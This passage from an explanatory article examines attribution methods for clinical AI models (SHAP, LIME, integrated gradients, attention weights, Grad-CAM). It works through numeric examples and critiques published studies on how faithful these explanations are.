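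Shapley values always sum to the difference between the model's output with all the words and its output with none. Adding the words one at a time, in any order, produces changes that sum to this difference, so the averages of those changes over all orders do too. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call this property local accuracy. They show that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that have it and also meet two other conditions. A missing input must get zero, and an input's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, a condition called consistency. This uniqueness result is one of the main arguments for SHAP, but it applies only after the analyst has decided what "missing" means.

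Nobody can compute the formula directly for 60 words, because the sum would have about 10¹⁸ terms. One approximation starts with no words, adds them one at a time in a random order and records how much each one changes the model's output. The analyst repeats this for many orders and averages the results. In the model where either word is enough, "slurred" contributes 4 if it comes before the other word and 0 if it comes after. After 100 random orders, the estimate for "slurred" typically misses the true value of 2 by about 0.2, and it takes 400 orders to halve that error. The two words' estimates add up to exactly 4 whenever both come from the same orders, so a correct total is no evidence that the analyst has drawn enough orders to divide it accurately.

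Lundberg and Lee's other approximation, Kernel SHAP, is LIME with different weights and without the limit of K words. A copy that keeps k of the M words gets the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of different copies of that size. For a ten-word call, a copy with one word or nine words gets 70 times the weight of a copy with five. LIME gives the one-word copy the least weight of all, because it is furthest from the original. Lundberg and Lee prove that their weights turn the regression coefficients into Shapley values, and they report that Kernel SHAP needs fewer queries than random orders for similar accuracy.

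### The same attribution for three different models

In the two-word example, the Shapley value of each word is 2 in all three models. The words can be added in only two orders, and each word comes first in one of them. If either word is enough, the first word added contributes 4 and the second contributes 0. If both are needed, the first contributes 0 and the second contributes 4.

A call-taker would see "slurred +2, incoherent +2" in all three cases. But suppose the patient's wife calls back and says the same things, and this time the speech recogniser misses "slurred".

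| Model | Shapley value of each word in the first call | Logit of the second call | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Both words are needed | 2 | −3 | 0.05 |
| Each word adds 2 | 2 | −1 | 0.27 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the first model still raises an alert and the other two don't. The Shapley values cannot predict this difference because averaging over orders removes the information. Deleting one word and rerunning the model once would recover it, so a developer who wants to know how changing a call would affect an alert should probably run that test.

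### What "missing" is compared with

So far, a missing word has meant one deleted from the transcript. A patient's age or blood pressure can't be deleted as simply, because most models need a number in every field. SHAP software usually substitutes values from a set of other patients, called background data. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list several possible references for the missing values, including all zeros, the population average and a sample of the training data. They argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions and that authors should report theirs.

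The three-word model from the first section illustrates the effect. Its weights were 3.0 for "numb", 2.5 for "suddenly" and −2.0 for "fever". For a linear model with independent inputs, a word's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value in this call and its background average. The husband's call contains "numb" and "suddenly" but not "fever".

| Background | "numb" | "suddenly" | "fever" | Sum |
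|---|---|---|---|---|
| An empty transcript | 3.00 | 2.50 | 0 | 5.50 |
| Ordinary helpline calls | 2.97 | 2.38 | 0.66 | 6.01 |
| Stroke calls | 1.20 | 1.50 | 0.10 | 2.80 |

The second row assumes that 1% of ordinary calls contain "numb", 5% "suddenly" and 33% "fever". The last figure is realistic, since "fever" occurred about once for every three non-stroke predictions in the Copenhagen test. The third row assumes 60%, 40% and 5% of stroke calls. Against ordinary calls, "fever" raises the logit by 0.66 although nobody in the husband's call said it, because mentions of fever in about a third of ordinary calls lower their average logit by that amount. Against stroke calls, "suddenly" overtakes "numb". All three rows are correct for the same model and the same call, but the second shows why the model singled out this call from ordinary ones, while the third shows how it differs from a typical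 stroke call.

### Two linked laboratory values

Background data cause more trouble when measurements depend on each other. Creatinine and urea are both waste products that build up in the blood when the kidneys fail, so they are often high together. Suppose that among 100 background patients, 16 have high values of both, four have only high creatinine, four have only high urea and 76 have neither. A model ignores urea completely:

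logit = −3 + 5 × "creatinine high"

A new patient has high values of both, so the logit is 2. The average logit of the background patients is −2, leaving a difference of 4 to divide between the two measurements.

Analysts commonly fill in a missing value in one of two ways. The marginal version draws it from all background patients, regardless of what is known about the new patient, while the conditional version draws it only from those who match what is known. If all that is known is that urea is high, the marginal version gives a 20% chance of high creatinine and the conditional version gives 80%, because 16 of the 20 patients with high urea also have high creatinine.

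| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Average logit, nothing known | −2 | −2 |
| Average logit, only creatinine known | 2 | 2 |
| Average logit, only urea known | −2 | 1 |
| Logit, both known | 2 | 2 |
| Attribution to creatinine | 4 | 2.5 |
| Attribution to urea | 0 | 1.5 |

The conditional version credits urea with 1.5 although the model never uses it. Urea gets this credit because it is informative about creatinine, so the value describes the patients as well as the model. A developer who wants to know whether the model depends on urea needs the marginal version.

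The marginal version also has a weakness, because it pairs this patient's high creatinine with the urea values of random patients, 80% of whom have normal urea. Only four of the 100 background patients have both high creatinine and normal urea. This doesn't affect the attributions here because the model ignores urea. But a neural network that uses both measurements would have few such patients in its training data, so its output for them may be close to arbitrary, and the attributions would still depend on that output. The conditional version mostly avoids such combinations, but it requires the analyst to estimate how each measurement depends on every possible set of the others.

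According to Sarpong and Commey, marginal and conditional Shapley values agree only when the inputs are independent, which is rare among laboratory values. Readers can also easily mistake which version researchers used. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional averages, but one of the simplifications they offer for computing them is to treat the inputs as independent, which gives the marginal version. If clinical researchers quote this definition and then run Kernel SHAP, they have probably reported marginal values.

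### Broken sentences and split words

Altering text can also produce unrealistic inputs, since a transcript that has lost half its words at random is unlike anything the model saw in training. Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, examined this with a language model they had trained to predict long hospital stays from discharge summaries. They wrote a short note about a 65-year-old woman with diabetes, kidney disease and chest pain, and used LIME to make 500 altered copies. The model predicted a long stay with a probability above 0.75 for 86 of them (17.2%), including one that read in part "Patient a 65-year-old with type diabetes, chronic disease."

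Miok and colleagues consider this a fundamental flaw, but the experiment shows only that the model gives confident answers to broken text. They do not report what probability the model gave the intact note, and a copy that still contains "chronic disease" and "nitroglycerin" may reasonably score high. The intact note was also unusual for this model, since all 467 summaries in the dataset came from patients with kidney stones. Still, the surrogate learns from the model's answers to broken text, so part of a LIME explanation describes how the model handles sentences that no doctor would write.

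Splitting words into pieces also changes the Shapley values. Many language models divide rare words into fragments called tokens, and an analyst can attribute to tokens or to whole words. If the software for the model in which either "slurred" or "incoherent" is enough splits "slurred" into "slur" and "red", which count only when both are present, there are three pieces and six orders in which to add them. "Incoherent" makes the difference in four of those orders and each fragment in one, so the Shapley values are 2.67 for "incoherent" and 0.67 for each fragment. The fragments of "slurred" add up to 1.33, although the whole word had a value of 2 and the model and its prediction have not changed. An expression split into several tokens can therefore lose credit to a synonym left whole, and adding up the tokens afterwards does not restore that credit.

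### What Shapley values provably cannot tell

Clinicians and developers often want to know how a model's output would change if one measurement were slightly different, but they can't learn this from a Shapley value. Suppose a model's only input is lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The model's logit is 2 at the patient's lactate of 4 and 0 at the reference value of 1. Attributions must sum to the difference between these logits, so lactate, as the only input, gets an attribution of +2. One such model's logit might rise steadily as lactate increases from 1 to 4 and beyond. Another's might peak at 3 when lactate is 3, then decline, passing through 2 when lactate is 4. If the patient's lactate rose slightly, the first model's logit would go up and the second's would go down. The attribution is +2 in both models because it depends on the difference between the logits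 at 1 and 4, not on the slope at 4.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) shows that this problem is general. Its theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the reference output. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution its own function would get alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, a gradient method.

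Take any two ways in which the output might respond to small changes in one input, such as rising and falling. A reader looks only at the attributions and uses some rule to decide which of the two is true of the model. The theorem states that, for any such rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity and specificity here are the rule's worst-case rates of correctly identifying each of the two kinds of model. A coin toss achieves 50% for both, which already reaches the formula's limit, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing. The proof constructs models like the two lactate curves to show that any local behaviour can occur with any attribution.

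The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around the patient's value and that the background data include values outside the small range in question. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof also extends to inputs with a limited number of values, as long as there are more than a few. An input that records only whether a word is present has only two values, so the theorem does not directly cover the word lists for stroke calls, although the "slurred" example shows a similar failure there. The theorem also assumes that the family of possible models is flexible enough to include functions made of straight pieces joined at corners. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition.

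Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on trained networks, because a worst-case result does not prove that attributions fail in practice. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, none of them clinical. They then used the attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. Predictions from SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all tests. Simpler local methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data but not on the images.

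If the model is linear, the attributions do show how it responds to changes in its inputs. For other models, the gradient gives the right answer for very small changes. For larger changes, the developer can change the input and query the model repeatedly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect more than 90% of cases in which a model is sensitive to a group of ten inputs, without false alarms, provided that the output never changes faster than the inputs do. The theorem does not affect additivity, so Shapley values still validly divide the difference from the reference. Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as showing that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is broader than what Bilodeau and colleagues prove.

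Their clinical example uses structured data rather than text. Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to study the eligibility criteria of cancer trials and took a value near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, which compares the risk of death between treatments. That inference can be wrong even with only two criteria. Suppose an age limit lowers the hazard ratio by 0.1 when the trial has no laboratory criterion and raises it by 0.1 when it has one. The two effects cancel, so the age limit's Shapley value is zero. A trial designer who dropped the limit as irrelevant would still change the hazard ratio, whether or not the trial had the laboratory criterion.

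### "Heartbeat" as a sign of danger

*Predicting Critical Outcomes in Suspected Cardiopulmonary Emergencies Using Dispatch Narratives* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applied SHAP to short notes that call-takers in Nanning, China, write during emergency calls. The study covered 38,523 patients with suspected heart or breathing problems. The researchers trained an ensemble of decision trees, rather than a deep network, on calls from 2021 to 2024 to predict death, persistent instability or rapid deterioration before arrival at hospital. They tested it on 10,191 calls from 2025. Adding the notes to age, sex, time of call and complaint category raised the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that the model ranks a random critical case above a random non-critical one, from 0.681 to 0.808.

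The most influential terms included "unresponsive", "coma", "breathing" and "heartbeat". "Heartbeat" raised the predicted risk because it mostly came from phrases such as "has no heartbeat" or "heartbeat stopped". "Breathing" often came from "can't breathe" or "stopped breathing". The negation was lost when the researchers prepared the text. They removed stop words (common words assumed to carry little information) and split the rest into pairs of Chinese characters, of which the model used the 300 most frequent. "Heartbeat" is two characters long in Chinese, so a pair that contains the whole word cannot also include "no".

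The attribution may well be faithful. Call-takers seldom have a reason to mention a normal heartbeat, so the word "heartbeat" alone is a good sign of danger in these notes, and the model appears to use it that way. But a reader could misinterpret the attribution, and the model could overestimate the risk when a note says "heartbeat is normal". Li, Shi and colleagues returned to the original phrases and printed examples next to the terms, which is the right remedy, though they don't report how often "heartbeat" appeared without a negation. Running the model on a few notes that mention a normal heartbeat would show whether the word raises the predicted risk there too.

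The sensible list also gives little indication of how accurate the predicted probabilities are. In 2025, 24.2% of cases were critical, down from 35.3% in the training years, and the model overestimated the risks. Its Brier score, which measures the error of predicted probabilities, was slightly worse than the score from giving every patient the average risk (0.188 against 0.183). SHAP values explain where a prediction came from, and they add up to it exactly even when it is too high.

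### A "Shapley-based" score that may be word deletion

A paper may also use the name Shapley for a simpler method. In *A pediatric emergency prediction model using natural language process*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a Korean medical language model on clinicians' notes about 87,759 children at one emergency department. The model predicted which children would need tests, treatment or admission and reached an AUROC of 0.839, compared with 0.715 for the best model based on word frequencies.

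Choi and colleagues call their explanations "Shapley-based", but they describe comparing the model's output when a word is included with its output when the word is omitted. Taken literally, this is occlusion, the same method as in the Copenhagen study. A Shapley value would require repeating the comparison with many different sets of the other words, which they do not mention. Their software may have done this, and they may have simplified their account. The difference matters because occlusion can miss a symptom that appears twice in the note in different words.

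The researchers took care to calculate scores for whole words, which are easier to read than the fragments the language model works with, drawn from a vocabulary of 16,424. They then compared the passages that the model treated as signs of an emergency with those an emergency specialist identified, and reported close agreement. Their evidence is a figure with marked passages. They don't report how many notes they compared or how often the model and the specialist agreed. Even a high rate of agreement would show only that the explanations are plausible to a specialist, not that they are faithful to the model.

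### Stop words in LIME explanations

LIME explanations of clinical text often highlight words like "and" or "was". In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok and colleagues collected the ten highest-ranked tokens from each of 20 discharge summaries. The most frequent included underscores, numbers, "no", "and" and "Your". After the researchers filtered out symbols and stop words, the list contained "pain", "blood", "cystoscopy" and "ureteral", which made the explanations look much more like medical reasoning.

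The filtered list may not be the better explanation. The underscores probably mark names and dates that the database's curators removed to protect patients, and the summary of a longer stay may well contain more of them. If the classifier uses underscores to recognise long stays, the unfiltered list is faithful, and the filter hides a fault the developer needs to know about. The filter also removes "no", so a finding and its absence look the same, as with "heartbeat".

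Miok and colleagues also deleted the top ten tokens from each of the 20 summaries, one after another. The first one or two deletions usually caused a sharp drop in the model's confidence, and deletions after the third or fourth changed little. Deleting random tokens had a weaker effect. LIME had therefore found some tokens that the model relied on, but the lower half of each list may have meant very little. The test somewhat understates the importance of the later tokens, because the earlier deletions had already caused much of the possible drop. Miok and colleagues also list instability between runs as a problem, but they infer it from LIME's random sampling and did not measure it.

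In *A Machine Learning Approach with Human-AI Collaboration for Automated Classification*, Chen, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a prediction is more likely to be wrong when LIME highlights only irrelevant words. Their classifier sorted safety reports from an American hospital's maternity units into seven types, such as medication problems and faulty equipment, and was right for 95 of 126 test reports. Two graduate students judged whether LIME had highlighted at least one word relevant to the predicted type. The classifier was right in 78 of 93 cases (84%) when LIME had highlighted a relevant word, and in 17 of 33 (52%) when it had not.

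This result is useful because reviewers can treat an implausible explanation as a sign that a report needs checking by hand. However, the second group had only 33 reports, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 68%. The study also did not test whether the classifier's own probability would have picked out the same doubtful reports, making LIME unnecessary for this purpose. Part of the difference in accuracy may arise simply because a report about a broken pump contains few words relevant to a wrong prediction such as "laboratory test".

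Relevance is also hard to judge. Chen and colleagues cite "our", "handle" and "or" as irrelevant words behind a correct prediction of an equipment problem. But a handle can be part of a device, and "or" may mean the operating room, which appears as "OR" among the most influential words for supply problems. They also cite stop words, including "not", as evidence that the classifier relies on the wrong things. However, "not" was one of the five most common influential words for failures of coordination, where the complaint is often that somebody did not do something.

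Some researchers remove such words before presenting the ranking. *Text-based predictions of COVID-19 diagnosis from self-reported chemosensory descriptions* (Li, Gerkin and colleagues, 2023) used SHAP on a language model that predicted COVID-19 from 1,232 people's descriptions of changes in smell and taste. The researchers excluded pronouns, articles and any word that occurred in fewer than 10% of the test descriptions. "Smell", "taste", "not" and "cannot" were among the words with strong contributions. However, the words were ranked by the absolute size of their SHAP values, which drops the sign. A reader therefore cannot tell from the ranking whether "not" made COVID-19 more or less likely, or whether it came from "could not smell anything" or "did not notice a change". The predictions were also weak, with an AUROC of 0.65 at best, so even a perfectly faithful ranking would mostly describe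 a model that had learned little about the disease.

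## Gradients, attention and heat maps

Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values need only a model's inputs and outputs, but explaining a single prediction may take thousands of input-output pairs. Developers with access to the network's internals can compute gradients or read attention weights in far fewer steps. They often colour a transcript or scan by these values. The resulting heat map can look convincing even when it has little to do with how the model reached its prediction.

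### The slope at one point

A gradient is the rise in the output per unit increase in one input while the other inputs stay the same. In the three-word model from the first section, the logit's gradients are the three weights. A deep network's gradients differ from patient to patient. Software calculates them by backpropagation, which works backwards from the output through the layers and which developers also use in training. One backward pass gives the gradient for every input, whether there are 60 or 60,000.

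The plain gradient fails when the output saturates, meaning that it is so near its limit that it barely changes with the input. Take a model with one input x, 0 when a finding is absent and 1 when fully present, and let the probability be sigmoid(6x). The probability is 0.50 at x = 0 and 0.998 at x = 1, but the slope at x = 1 is only 6 × 0.998 × 0.0025, or about 0.015. A developer relying on this gradient would conclude that the finding hardly matters, although it raised the probability by about 0.50.

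Using logits solves the problem here, since the logit is 6x and its slope is 6 everywhere. But the units inside a network can saturate too. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). A ReLU is a common hidden unit that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero. In a model of this shape, the gradient would give a laboratory value no credit for the prediction if the value were far above the level where the output stops rising.

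### Adding up the slopes

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. The method starts from a reference input, moves in a straight line to the patient's actual input and averages the slopes along the way. The attribution to input i is

IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x(i) ] dα

Here x is the patient's input, x′ is the reference, F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the patient's input. In the sigmoid example with a reference of 0, the slope is 1.5 at the start, 0.27 halfway and 0.015 at the end. The average slope over the whole line is 0.50, which equals the rise in probability from the reference to the patient's input.

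Like Shapley values, integrated gradients always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. But software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps, and too few steps give the wrong total. If the software takes the slope at the end of each step, the sigmoid example gives 0.31 with four steps, 0.46 with 20 and 0.49 with 100. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct one, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check the total and add steps if it is off.

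Attribution methods can agree on the total change in a model's output but divide it differently among the inputs. Suppose the output is the smaller of two scores, one for symptoms and one for blood tests, and a patient scores 1 on symptoms and 3 on blood tests. With a reference of zero for both, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients attribute the whole rise to the symptom score, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the reference to the patient's scores. Shapley values attribute 0.5 to each score. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

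The straight line from the reference to the input is also a choice. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) considers other paths, all of which preserve completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two inputs with the same role and the same values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to claims that the method is unique, and they propose other sets of conditions that only this method satisfies. Such proofs help a developer who already accepts the conditions, but they don't establish which division of credit is most useful to a clinician.

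### What "no word" or "no blood pressure" means

The reference input strongly affects the result, as it did for SHAP. Suppose a model predicts death in hospital, its logit falls by 0.05 for every extra unit of systolic blood pressure, and a patient has a pressure of 90.

| Reference pressure | Attribution to blood pressure |
|---|---|
| 0 | −4.5 |
| 110 (average in the training data) | +1.0 |
| 120 (healthy adult) | +1.5 |

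Against a reference of 0, a dangerously low blood pressure seems to protect the patient, because it is better than a pressure of 0. Few clinicians would choose that reference, but a developer could easily use it by accident when setting every input to 0. If the developer has first rescaled the measurements so that 0 stands for the training average, the same setting gives the second row. "No blood pressure" could also mean that nobody measured it. Hospital records do have such gaps, and a gap may itself be informative, since staff measure the sickest patients most often.

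A language model converts each word into a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers, and Sundararajan and colleagues use a vector of zeros as the reference for text. No word has this vector, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of zeros represents a word with no importance. The points between the reference and a word's vector are not words either, so the attribution for "numb" averages the network's slopes at inputs such as half the vector for "numb". In a classifier like the Copenhagen one, whose inputs record which words occur, a vector of zeros represents an empty transcript, but the halfway points still don't represent any possible call.

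For images, the usual reference is a black picture. The formula multiplies each slope by the difference between the pixel and its reference, so a black pixel gets an attribution of zero. On a chest X-ray, air is dark, and a collapsed lung shows up as a dark area without the usual markings. A model could rely heavily on that darkness, yet the heat map would leave most of it blank. A developer can instead average the attributions over many references. According to *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024), they then add up to the model's output minus its mean output for the references.

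### Dividing the score layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards from the output, but it distributes the score itself. The output unit's score goes to the units in the layer below in proportion to what each one contributed, and the software repeats this for every layer until it reaches the inputs. In the basic version, the relevance R of unit j is

R(j) = Σ [ a(j) × w(j,k) / Σ a(i) × w(i,k) ] × R(k)

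The outer sum runs over the units k that receive a signal from j, and the inner sum runs over all units i that send a signal to k. Here a(j) is the strength of unit j's signal, and w(j,k) is the weight of its connection to k.

Suppose a small network gives a call a score of 2. One hidden unit contributes 3, of which 2 comes from "numb" and 1 from "suddenly". A second contributes −1, all of it from "fever". The relevance is therefore 2 for "numb", 1 for "suddenly" and −1 for "fever". Multiplying each input by its gradient gives the same three numbers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites a proof that a common version of the relevance method is equivalent to input times gradient in ReLU networks without constant terms.

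In other networks the results can differ, and Sundararajan and colleagues object that relevance propagation can depend on irrelevant details of the network. They construct two networks that give identical outputs for every input, yet relevance propagation assigns them different attributions. Training could produce either network by chance, so two hospitals could have models that give the same output for every patient but display different explanations.

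### Why developers display attention weights

Attention weights need no extra calculation because the network already computes them for every prediction. In the simplest design, an encoder turns each word into a hidden state, a vector that also carries information about the surrounding words. The network scores each hidden state and converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It then makes its prediction from the weighted average of the hidden states. The weights look like each word's percentage contribution to the prediction, so they are easy to show as shading over a clinical note.

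Attention also makes some models more accurate. In *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) added attention to an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, and raised its AUROC by about 10 points across tasks such as predicting readmission or death. However, a logistic regression on word counts did about as well (0.82 against 0.83 for death within a year), and anyone can read its weights directly.

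An attention weight doesn't include the direction of a word's effect or the content of its hidden state, and an attribution needs both. A phrase that counts strongly against a diagnosis can therefore have the largest weight. Suppose "the" has a weight of 0.8 and a hidden state worth 0 to the logit, while "numb" has a weight of 0.2 and a hidden state worth 10 before weighting. "Numb" supplies the entire logit of 2, but "the" gets most of the shading. Hidden states also mix information from several words. If every hidden state in a note already encodes the diagnosis and is worth 2, the logit is 2 whatever the weights are, because the weights sum to 1.

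### Two papers with opposite titles

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested how often this happens. Two of their tasks used discharge summaries from intensive-care patients to predict whether a patient had a diagnosis code for diabetes and whether a patient's anaemia was acute or chronic. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

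The first experiment compared the ranking of words by attention with their rankings by gradient and by single-word deletion. The measure was Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On the two clinical tasks, tau was between 0.38 and 0.47. A tau of 0.4 means that two rankings put about 70% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. In a simple model that did not mix information between words, agreement with gradients was much better, at 0.68 and 0.81.

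In the second experiment, they shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times for each text and kept everything else in the network fixed. The output often barely changed, even when one word had originally held most of the weight. In the third, they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. The difference could range from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights with no overlap, and for many texts it came close to the maximum. The exception was patients whom the model classed as diabetic. A few words in their summaries reveal the diagnosis, and moving the weight to other words did change the prediction.

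Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the first experiment but object to the other two. Jain and Wallace had cut the weights loose from the network that computed them and chosen new ones separately for every text. No trained model had produced those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention offers an explanation rather than the only possible one, so a second set of weights with the same output does not make the first set false. They proposed four tests of their own:

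- They fixed all the weights to be equal. The F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia, but hardly changed for two sets of news articles. If a model performs as well without attention, its weights are not worth interpreting.
- They retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. For patients without diabetes they varied a great deal, which makes the large differences found by Jain and Wallace less remarkable.
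- They passed the weights to a simpler model that sees each word in isolation, to find out whether the weights help it.
- They trained a complete second network to match the first one's predictions while using different weights.

The last test produced such networks for both clinical tasks. For diabetes, a network could move its weights by 0.41 on the 0.69 scale and keep an F1 of 0.775, but at 0.65 its F1 fell to 0.690. For anaemia, the weights could move by 0.58 without any loss. The F1 scores of the simpler model show whether the alternative weights were as useful as the originals:

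| Weights given to the simpler model | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simpler model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| From the network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The diabetes results support Wiegreffe and Pinter, since the original weights clearly contain information that the alternatives lack. They attribute the lack of similar support in the anaemia results to the skew of the data, the small number of informative words in such summaries and an alternative that stayed closer to the original than in the other tasks, though 0.58 is still most of the way to the maximum. The test also uses a different model to measure whether attention picks out words that are useful for the task, so it is weaker evidence that the weights match what the original network computes. Wiegreffe and Pinter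 conclude that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that anyone looking for the one faithful explanation should be cautious given their results.

Jain and colleagues repeated the original experiments on more clinical notes, including the records of 7,174 patients who had hip or knee surgery, and again found that attention weights agreed only weakly with gradients (0.24 to 0.49). They also replaced the attention weights with fixed ones taken from the logistic regression. AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.80 for death within a year and rose from 0.79 to 0.81 for complications of knee surgery. Because the network performed about as well with another model's weights, there is little reason to treat its own attention weights as the cause of its predictions.

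### Where the dispute stands

Later work has narrowed both positions. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) criticises Kendall's tau because hundreds of irrelevant words at the bottom of the rankings add noise. Jain and Wallace had anticipated this objection and replied that the noise should equally weaken the agreement between gradients and deletion, which was much stronger. The Pearson correlation between attention and gradients was 0.65 for diabetes and 0.63 for anaemia. A network redesigned to make its hidden states less alike raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.72. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reproduced the trained alternatives for classification but could not produce them for question answering or judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most clinical prediction models are classifiers,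 so the narrower result still applies to them.

Bastings and Filippova, cited in *Order in the Court* (2021), ask why the field worries about the faithfulness of attention when methods designed for attribution already exist. Attention can also be combined with gradients. Serrano and Smith removed words in order of importance and checked how soon the decision flipped. Ranking words by attention together with its gradient worked better than ranking them by attention alone, according to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021).

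Developers still display attention weights, and sometimes test them. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which predicts the laws that apply to a court case, restates the arguments for and against using attention as an explanation. It shows the sentences with the highest weights, then deletes them to see whether the predictions change. Clinical developers could do the same with a discharge summary, using attention to quickly find candidate sentences and deletion to test whether the prediction depends on them. The test matters even more for current language models, which have many layers of attention with several sets of weights in each. A developer who shows one set has to justify choosing it, and no set captures the other ways a word can affect the output.

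### Pauses and the word "I" in anxious speech

*Predicting Generalized Anxiety Disorder From Impromptu Speech Transcripts* (Teferra and Rose, 2023) applied integrated gradients to a language model with many attention layers. Its 2,000 participants spoke to a camera for five minutes about why they deserved their dream job and filled in a seven-item anxiety questionnaire. The model used automatic transcripts to predict who scored above the screening threshold. It reached an AUROC of 0.64, against 0.58 for a logistic regression on counts of word categories. Balancing the two groups left 1,240 people, with about 250 in the test set. An AUROC from a test set that small has a margin of error of roughly 0.07, so chance could account for much of the difference between the models.

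Teferra and Rose then counted the words whose attribution was above 0.05 or below −0.05:

| Token | High attributions | Towards anxious | Towards not anxious |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 3,459 | 88% | 12% |
| Silent pause | 14,490 | 20% | 80% |
| Filled pause ("um", "uh") | 3,434 | 59% | 41% |
| "and" | 1,595 | 57% | 43% |

The table shows that the same word can push the prediction either way depending on its context, which a word count cannot show. But the percentages cover only the occurrences that passed the threshold. For "I", that is fewer than three per speaker, although each speaker had to talk about themselves for five minutes. The "silent pause" is a full stop that the transcription software inserts when it detects a pause. The language model had learned from ordinary writing that a full stop ends a sentence, so the attribution given to the pause may reflect punctuation as much as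 silence.

Teferra and Rose read the passages around the high-scoring words to find out which contexts mattered. They concluded that "I" pointed towards anxiety when a filled pause followed it, as in "I have um I worked very well", and away from anxiety when the speaker said something positive about themselves, as in "I am imaginative". Yet they also list "I" followed by "am" or "have" as an anxious pattern, with the example "I am able to relate". For silent pauses, all 11,557 cases that pointed away from anxiety fit one pattern, a pause in a correct sentence without an "um". Teferra and Rose acknowledge that these patterns are subjective. They suggest that confident people start with "I" and that anxious people speak less grammatically. Both explanations are plausible, but the attributions alone can't confirm them. Adding an "um" after "I" in a hundred transcripts and rerunning the model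 would test the first pattern directly.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Most networks for medical images are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the picture and record where each filter responds. After many layers, this produces a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each showing where one learned pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM colours the image according to these maps. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (Murtaza, 2026) describes the steps. The software calculates the gradient of the score for one diagnosis with respect to every cell of a feature map and averages these gradients to get the map's weight. It multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and sets negative totals to zero. It then enlarges the grid to the size of the image and lays it on top.

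Suppose one feature map responds to white patches, with a weight of 0.5, and another responds to clear lung edges, with a weight of −0.2. A cell with responses of 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 and shows up in a warm colour. A cell with responses of 0 and 5 gets −1, which the method sets to zero, so the heat map leaves out evidence against the diagnosis.

The grid also limits the detail. A common network turns an image 224 pixels wide into maps of seven by seven cells. On a chest X-ray that covers 35 centimetres, each cell is five centimetres wide, so Grad-CAM cannot outline a one-centimetre nodule. Enlarging the grid smooths the colours and makes the map look more precise than it is.

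### Heat maps from networks that know nothing

Adebayo and colleagues tested in 2018 whether heat maps depend on the model. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heat maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same heat maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps could not explain the link between a scan and its diagnosis.

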